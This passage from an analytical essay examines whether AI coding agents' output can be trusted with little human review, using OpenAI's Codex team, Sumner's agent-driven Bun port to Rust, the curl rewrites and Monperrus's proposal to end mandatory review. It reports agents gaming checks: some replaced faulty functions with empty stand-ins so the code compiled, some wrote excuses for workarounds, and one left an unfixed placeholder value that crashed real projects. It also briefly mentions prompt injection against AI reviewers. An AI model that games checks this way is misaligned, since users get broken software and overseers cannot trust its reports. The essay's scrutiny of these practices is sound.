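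Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who can't read every pull request and uses a "representative sample" of the code to see where people are struggling. A random sample could show this well, but he doesn't say how many changes he reads or how he picks them.

### Rules in place of readers

The team tried never to give an agent the same feedback twice. Suppose the app stalls because a network request waits indefinitely for a reply. An engineer asks Codex to add a time limit to that request and to update the team's reliability guide to require one for every network request. The team can then add a lint rule, an automatic check of the source code, that rejects any request without a time limit. The rule's error message includes instructions for the fix, so the agent can correct its own work.

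Structural tests enforce the program's design in the same way. The team divided each part of the app into layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in one direction only. A change that breaks this rule fails the test, whether or not a person reviews it.

AI reviewers handle less mechanical questions. In his talk *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo described reviewers that specialise in areas such as security and reliability and examine every new version of a change. (OpenAI also has an AI reviewer for the whole company.) The team told the reviewers to favour merging and not to raise minor problems. The agent that wrote the change has to answer their comments but can postpone or reject them. The team allowed this because the agent had at first acted on every comment, and some changes never reached a final version.

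Codex also copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Later they wrote down their principles and had agents search for violations and open pull requests to fix them. Lopopolo says people can review most of these pull requests in under a minute. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour can read about seven lines in a minute.

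A lint rule checks all the code, however much the agents write, and can catch nearly every instance of the exact pattern it describes. But someone has to notice a kind of mistake before writing a rule against it. A rule can check that a network request has a time limit, but not whether the app should be making that request.

Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, made a similar criticism in *Harness Engineering* (2026). She pointed out that the measures OpenAI described are for keeping the code maintainable, and she found no account of how the team verified that the app did what it should. That is slightly too harsh, because Lopopolo describes Codex starting the app, reproducing a bug, and recording videos of the failure and the fix. Still, the agent that wrote the fix also decides what to test and whether the result looks right. Böckeler also noted that OpenAI has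 an interest in people believing that AI can maintain its own code. Lopopolo reports no count of defects, reverts or incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much the rules and reviewers miss.

The engineers also lost some of the knowledge they would have gained by reviewing each other's changes. Lopopolo said he had often lost track of the state of the code. A teammate once replaced the tool that agents used to control the app, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. The seven-person team now meets for 45 minutes every day to share what has changed, which takes more than five hours of combined working time.

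A serious mistake would probably have done limited harm. In February the product's users were a few hundred OpenAI employees and some outside testers. Before merged changes reached them, a person had to decide to prepare a release and approve a quick test of the app. Lopopolo also noted that his team had started with an empty repository, and warned others not to assume its methods would work for them.

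He admits that merging with so few checks "would be irresponsible" for a team that produces less code. He argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, fixing a mistake takes little effort, while waiting delays a lot of work. He is right about the effort of repairing the code, but the harm a fault does before it is fixed depends on who is using the app, and high output doesn't reduce it.

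### Eleven days to translate Bun

People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner thought rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers about a year.

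Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he had Claude port Bun from Zig to Rust, with up to 64 agents working at once. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he merged the result on 14 May 2026, after 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents didn't see the translating agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught a change that would have freed the same memory twice. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute's output.

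The original code would take about 1,340 hours to read, but the Rust version is longer. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. A count posted to the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* found about 929,000 lines of Rust in the repository, of which 732,000 were code and the rest comments and blank lines. In July, Sumner put the total at about 780,000 lines, which would take 1,950 hours to read, roughly a year's work for one person. Checking the Rust against the original would require reading both, which would take about 3,300 hours.

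### What Sumner read

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned this into a guide for the agents. Sumner read the guide and a table describing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. While it ran, he read the agents' output for signs of trouble and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. He also says he read "a lot of the code", with the Zig and Rust side by side.

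He doesn't say how much that was or how he chose it. If he had read for ten hours on each of the 11 days, he could have covered 44,000 lines at 400 an hour, less than 6% of the Rust code. He probably read much less, because he was also running the project.

When Sumner found a problem, he usually changed the agents' instructions and let them fix the code. For example, when he told the agents to make the program compile, some replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments to excuse workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and within a few hours the agents had stopped both practices. Correcting repeated mistakes this way let him improve far more code than he had time to read.

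### What the tests caught and missed

Two AI reviewers had checked every line of the first translation, but none of the code worked, and the compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. The reviewers weren't entirely to blame, since Sumner had told the agents not to compile anything while they were translating. But the errors show why he couldn't have relied on AI review alone.

Bun's tests provided a much stronger check. They are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. When the agents first ran the full set on Bun's test servers, 972 test files had failures. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six systems he tested, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't deleted or skipped any tests.

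By 8 July he knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. One came from a line that performs an operation and checks the result. The line looks almost the same in Zig and Rust, but Zig always runs it, while Rust leaves all of it, including the operation, out of the version that users get. This broke a feature that reloads edited web pages for some projects. Even a careful reviewer comparing the two lines could have missed the difference.

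A reader would have been more likely to catch another of the 19. An agent had set a storage size to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment calling it a placeholder until a later phase of the work, but nobody changed it back. The smaller size cut the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects were large enough to crash it. Anyone who opened the file could have spotted the problem from the comment, but no test used enough filenames to reveal it.

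Sumner's count of nineteen regressions, very few for so much code, could include only the faults that somebody had noticed within eight weeks, before the first official release of the Rust version. The Bun team released that version in August (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). Two weeks later, Sumner followed it with *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), which fixed 202 issues, but he didn't say how many came from the port.

It is also hard to say how many memory faults the port introduced. An unofficial summary of the repository, Changelog's *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge. Three weeks later, Changelog's *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026) reports a day of fixes for memory faults, including some that let the program use memory it had already released. The agents may have created these faults or copied them from the Zig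 version.

There is also evidence that the port improved Bun. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. One of them leaked about 3 megabytes every time a program used Bun to bundle its code. Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and with connections that didn't recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version and found that these problems were gone.

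In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, questioned whether tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code were enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, since AI reviewers had read all of it and Sumner some of it. But Kelley is right that passing the tests is no evidence that behaviour they never check is correct, as the filename limit showed. His argument is weaker for memory faults, because Rust's compiler now catches many that the tests used to miss.

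The compiler can't fully check code marked "unsafe", which Bun needs to work with libraries written in other languages. In July, Bun had about 27,000 lines of this code. A person could read them in roughly 68 hours, compared with 1,950 hours for all the code, but Sumner doesn't say whether anyone has. Reading them would be a sensible way to look for memory faults, though it probably wouldn't have found the reloading bug or the filename limit, which came from code not marked unsafe.

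A mistake in Bun could have affected far more people than one in OpenAI's product. Claude Code began using the merged port on 17 June, two months before its official release in Bun 1.4. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. According to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed" the change. An AI system had carried out 11 rounds of security review for him since the merge, and he was continuously feeding Bun's parsers unusual input to try to break them. People reviewed the fixes from that testing.

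### Why a port is easier to check

A port should behave like the original program. If the two versions of Bun give different results, something has probably gone wrong, and nobody has to read the code to find that out. The tests existed before the agents began the translation, so they don't reflect any misunderstanding that arose during it. The Rust code follows the Zig closely, so Sumner's team already understood its design.

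In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that repeating the rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. He quotes the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks Claude Fable does best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

OpenAI's team had no older program to compare with its new one. Codex wrote both the code and the tests, so the same mistake about what a feature was for could appear in both, and the tests would still pass. The engineers had to decide what the app should do, and Lopopolo said he still spent a lot of time guiding agents through features with no existing screens to work from. Maintainers also often reject new code that passes tests.

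### The curl rewrites

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. In late 2026 he learned that other people had used agents to rewrite it in Rust at least twice. One project turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, at a claimed cost of $8,600. Reading the Rust code would take a person 850 hours.

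In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), Stenberg was amused but not very impressed by the rewrites. He noted that AI models had trained on curl's code for years, and that its documentation and thousands of tests amounted to a perfect specification. In his view, writing the code once was never the hard part of making software. While the agents were working, his team fixed about 200 bugs in the original, and the new version has none of those fixes. The curl rewrites have to keep up with a program that his team is still changing. Bun avoided this problem because its own developers replaced the old version with the new one and kept improving it.

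He also questions how much Rust would help. His project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and he thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them. The other 67 were different kinds of mistakes, which agents could copy into Rust without causing a compiler error.

Even curl's tests miss many bugs. In November an Anthropic service scanned the original program and reported 45 possible vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team judged five to be real vulnerabilities and another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Curl's existing tests had caught none of these 41, so a rewrite could pass those tests with the same faults or others just as bad.

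Stenberg had not spoken to the developers and didn't know whether the rewrites were meant to be more than demonstrations. If they are only demonstrations, the developers risk little beyond their own time and money. More would be at risk if other programs started using a rewrite in place of curl, which handles internet transfers on billions of devices.

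## The proposal to end mandatory human review

The team at OpenAI made human review optional because its agents wrote more code than the engineers could read. In *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm argues that most software teams should do the same. His argument has three premises. The first is that agents can serve every purpose of code review, faster and more cheaply than people. The second is that human review of agent-written code gives little assurance and can't keep up with the volume. The third is that the drawbacks of requiring human review now outweigh its benefits.

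Monperrus would let agents approve most small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactors without human review. A person would review a change only if it was high-risk, involved a new architectural choice, fell under regulation or left the reviewing agents unsure. The proposal is less drastic than the paper's title suggests, and Meta and Vercel already do something like it for part of their code. But the paper presents no new experiment, so the strength of its argument depends on the earlier research behind it.

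### Code that passes its tests

Monperrus's main evidence that agents are capable enough is SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a real issue from an open-source Python project and runs tests on its fix. The best score rose from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years. SWE-bench measures how well agents write code, and his evidence on how well they review it comes largely from studies from 2022 and 2023. In the newer tests described above, AI reviewers caught from 8% to 80% of known defects.

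The tests are lenient even as a measure of writing code. In METR's study, the four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests without knowing who or what had written each one. Of the 265 that had passed SWE-bench's tests, the maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half, depending on the model. They objected to the style of some patches, but others broke existing code or didn't solve the problem.

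Some of those rejections reflect how maintainers judge patches more than the quality of the code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, even though their projects had once merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets a corrected rate of 50%. The correction cuts the average gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer from 35 percentage points to 24. Maintainers would still reject roughly half of the patches that passed. The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, but even a rate of 54% would leave a gap of about 17 points.

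This is a good reason not to treat a SWE-bench score as proof that code is ready to merge. It is weaker evidence about whether agents can review code. Each model had one attempt, with no feedback, and no AI reviewer checked the result. A reviewing agent might have raised the same objections as the maintainers, and the coding agent might then have fixed its patch. The 68% also slightly supports Monperrus's argument, because it suggests that human approval depends a good deal on who reviews the code.

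The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about the data, concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, but noted that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, is the closest thing to a newer measurement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards for merging code into scoring rules. A patch that breaks any essential rule scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

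Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version of the benchmark and 45.5% on a new, harder one, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The June and October figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because the revised version gives zero to runs that unfairly used the internet to find a solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). But the gain is large enough that the forum post's conclusion looks out of date. The scores slightly understate how many patches met every essential rule, because those patches can lose points for lesser faults. Even so, the best models probably fail about half of these hard tasks on the first attempt.

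In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would be split between two places. FrontierCode has a language model judge code quality against the maintainers' written rules, which supports Monperrus's view that agents can enforce a project's standards, although somebody first had to spend a week writing those standards down.

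### Missed defects and shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, whereas an unsure person would usually say so. He proposes training AI reviewers to report uncertainty, and requiring several of them to agree before a merge.

If each of three reviewers catches a third of the defects and their misses are independent, together they catch about 70%. If they all miss the same defects, they still catch only a third. False alarms also add up. Three independent reviewers that each wrongly block 2% of sound changes would together block almost 6%.

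A model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, so he would use specialised reviewers for security. He cites benchmarks in which recent models found more vulnerabilities than conventional scanning tools. This seems sensible for known kinds of vulnerability, but it does less to catch a misread requirement, which a security specialist isn't looking for.

He acknowledges that no defence completely stops prompt injection, the hidden instructions that Vercel also tries to guard against, and that human reviewers aren't vulnerable to it.

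Another objection is that agents may not understand a program's overall design. Monperrus replies that design belongs in planning documents and dedicated reviews, because people reading pull requests mostly comment on surface faults. He is right about the comments, but many design decisions, such as how to use that warning function, are too small for any planning document.

### Hurried review compared with none

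Monperrus says human review of agents' code turns into a rubber stamp, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. He cites a 2015 paper about Microsoft, which offers little evidence about coding agents. Better evidence has appeared since, including the silent approvals at the company that doubled its pull requests.

Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes colleagues at Google Cloud reflexively clicking "Approve" when agents sent them a constant stream of small requests. Most of these requests came while an agent was still working, before it had finished a pull request, but the habit could easily carry over to pull request reviews.

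Approval doesn't even show that a change does what its description claims. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make programs faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. Many of the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. A maintainer skimming a change would probably not notice that it failed to speed up the program, but an automated speed test might reveal it.

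This is fairly strong evidence that hurried review is weak. But a weak check can still catch some defects, so a team wouldn't necessarily be better off with no human review. In the running example, suppose an automated reviewer has already found 33 of the week's 100 defects, and a person has five hours to look for the other 67. The table assumes that a quick skim finds 7% of the defects in the code it covers, that a careful reading finds 70%, and that the riskiest tenth of the code contains 40% of the remaining defects.

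| What the person does with five hours | Defects the person catches | Defects left |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 67 |
| Skims everything | 5 | 62 |
| Reads a random tenth carefully | 5 | 62 |
| Reads the riskiest tenth carefully | 19 | 48 |

Skimming is a poor use of the five hours, but dropping it helps only if the reviewer uses the time for something better. Monperrus's proposal makes most sense as a way to move attention to risky changes. A team that cancelled human review and spent the time writing more code would be following half of the proposal. Hurried approvals could also do harm if colleagues trust them and test less, though no study has measured this.

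Moving attention requires knowing where the risk is. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same repositories. When merged, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest. Within a repository, the clearest sign of a later fix was the number of commits a change had taken. Meta's risk score did much better at predicting incidents, but Meta trained it on years of its own incident records, and most teams don't have such records. Those teams can at least rank changes by how much harm a fault would do, without knowing how likely a fault is.

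### The price of rare failures

Monperrus cites research finding that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and that changes often wait more than a day. He calls agent reviews instantaneous, but Anthropic's agent review takes about 20 minutes. It still costs less than most companies would pay an engineer to read 200 lines properly.

The benefit side is harder to estimate, and Monperrus gives no figure for it. Leaving aside ordinary defects, reading a change is worth the time if

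q × s × C > cost of reading

where q is the chance that the change contains a severe fault the automated checks missed, s is the chance that a reader notices it, and C is the harm it would do. Suppose half an hour of an engineer's time costs $50 and the reader notices half of such faults. If a fault would cost $10,000, reading pays when at least one change in 100 contains one. If it would cost $1 million, one in 10,000 is enough.

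No ordinary team can measure a rate that low. By the rule of three, a team would need about 30,000 changes without a severe failure to be confident that fewer than one in 10,000 causes one. At 100 pull requests a week, that would take almost six years, and the team would surely change its agents several times in that period. Monperrus writes that the point where human review stops being worth its cost "has already been reached". A team's own records couldn't confirm or refute that claim for severe failures.

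Human readers may also be bad at finding these faults. If they notice only one in 20, the million-dollar fault must occur in at least one change in 1,000 for reading to be worth its cost. At Anthropic, the AI reviewer, not the engineer, caught the routine-looking change that would have broken authentication.

Monperrus's exception for high-risk changes covers the severe failures that a team can foresee. Those it can't foresee are a problem for his plan, and companies may have little incentive to look for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which automating work keeps getting cheaper, while checking it stays expensive because experts are scarce and faults can take a long time to show. Companies then deploy unverified work, and hidden risks build up. A company's accounts would show the saved hours immediately, but the losses might come years later, and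 customers would bear some of them.

### Code that nobody understands

Review also teaches people how the program works. Monperrus thinks agents can do this better, by explaining each change more fully than a busy colleague would in a comment. But an explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it, and reading it takes up some of the same limited time. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people learn, and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. These also take people's time, as do the daily meetings at OpenAI, and he leaves them out when he compares benefits and drawbacks.

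In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) asks how an engineer on call at 2 a.m. will fix code that even its author can't explain. Osmani also describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had time to review that much code, though it wasn't necessarily bad.

Practitioners seem to share the concern. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% pause a review of AI-written code, about twice the share for human-written code. Rahman and colleagues suggest that, over the long term, a team could build up "understanding and ownership debt", meaning code it has to maintain but that nobody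 understands or feels responsible for. They haven't measured whether this happens.

People might also get worse at reviewing. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists declining skills among the reasons human checks become less reliable as agents gain autonomy. It also calls for longer studies of how AI-assisted work affects reviewers. Under Monperrus's plan, people would review only the hardest changes and get less practice on easy ones. Whether that would make them noticeably worse is an open question.

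### Keeping a person responsible

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives agents much of the same work as Monperrus does, but allows only human reviewers to merge changes. Agents can check a change and report on it, and a permanent log links each AI judgement to the person who authorised it. The paper acknowledges that a developer who trusts a misleading security report from an agent might approve a dangerous change, and that it would then be hard to say who was responsible.

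*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) takes that point much further, arguing that personal responsibility becomes impossible once changes arrive faster than people can verify them. It defines verifying a change as understanding what it does and what could go wrong, so seeing that the tests passed doesn't count. In the running example, a reviewer who can properly read ten pull requests a week but signs off on 100 would be responsible for the other 90 in name only. This supports Monperrus's complaint about rubber stamps, but it leaves open who should answer for the code instead.

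One response is to limit agents to what people can check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing whether people understand what an agent is doing before giving it more freedom, and always requiring human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread harm. It cites a controlled study by Chen and colleagues in which people who didn't understand an agent's behaviour were reluctant to hand over more work, even as the agent became more capable.

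Agents can also make their work easier to check. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests don't always reduce human effort, and suggests visual previews and interactive summaries. Osmani would have agents split their work into small pieces and require authors to include proof that a change works. These measures might let a reviewer check 20 pull requests a week instead of 10. The team in the example would still have to give up most of what its agents produce, which few companies will want to do.

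The two camps have moved closer together. In January, Osmani wrote that human sign-off wasn't going away. In October, Willison quoted a piece Osmani had co-written on how the Claude Code team reviews code. The piece calls "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong. The team instead asks which check, human or automated, is most likely to catch a given problem. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, likewise accepts that agents have replaced the person reading line by line for defects, but not review itself.

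### Laws and audit rules

Monperrus would keep human approval where "a named human must bear legal accountability", but he doesn't name a law that requires it. Some of the best-known rules are less specific than this suggests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. It doesn't govern who approves changes to ordinary software. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to have internal controls over financial reporting but doesn't prescribe code review. Meta nevertheless excludes code covered by that law from its automated approvals.

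Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to review custom software before release, either by hand or with automated tools. If people do the review, the reviewer can't be the author, and management has to approve the result. Changes also need documented approval from an authorised person. A payments company could therefore have agents review the code, but it would probably still need a person to authorise the release.

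A company may also have promised its customers or auditors that a second person approves every change. If so, it has to keep that promise or change it. Approval records alone might not reveal a breach, as the coding agent's approvals at Bashi AI showed.
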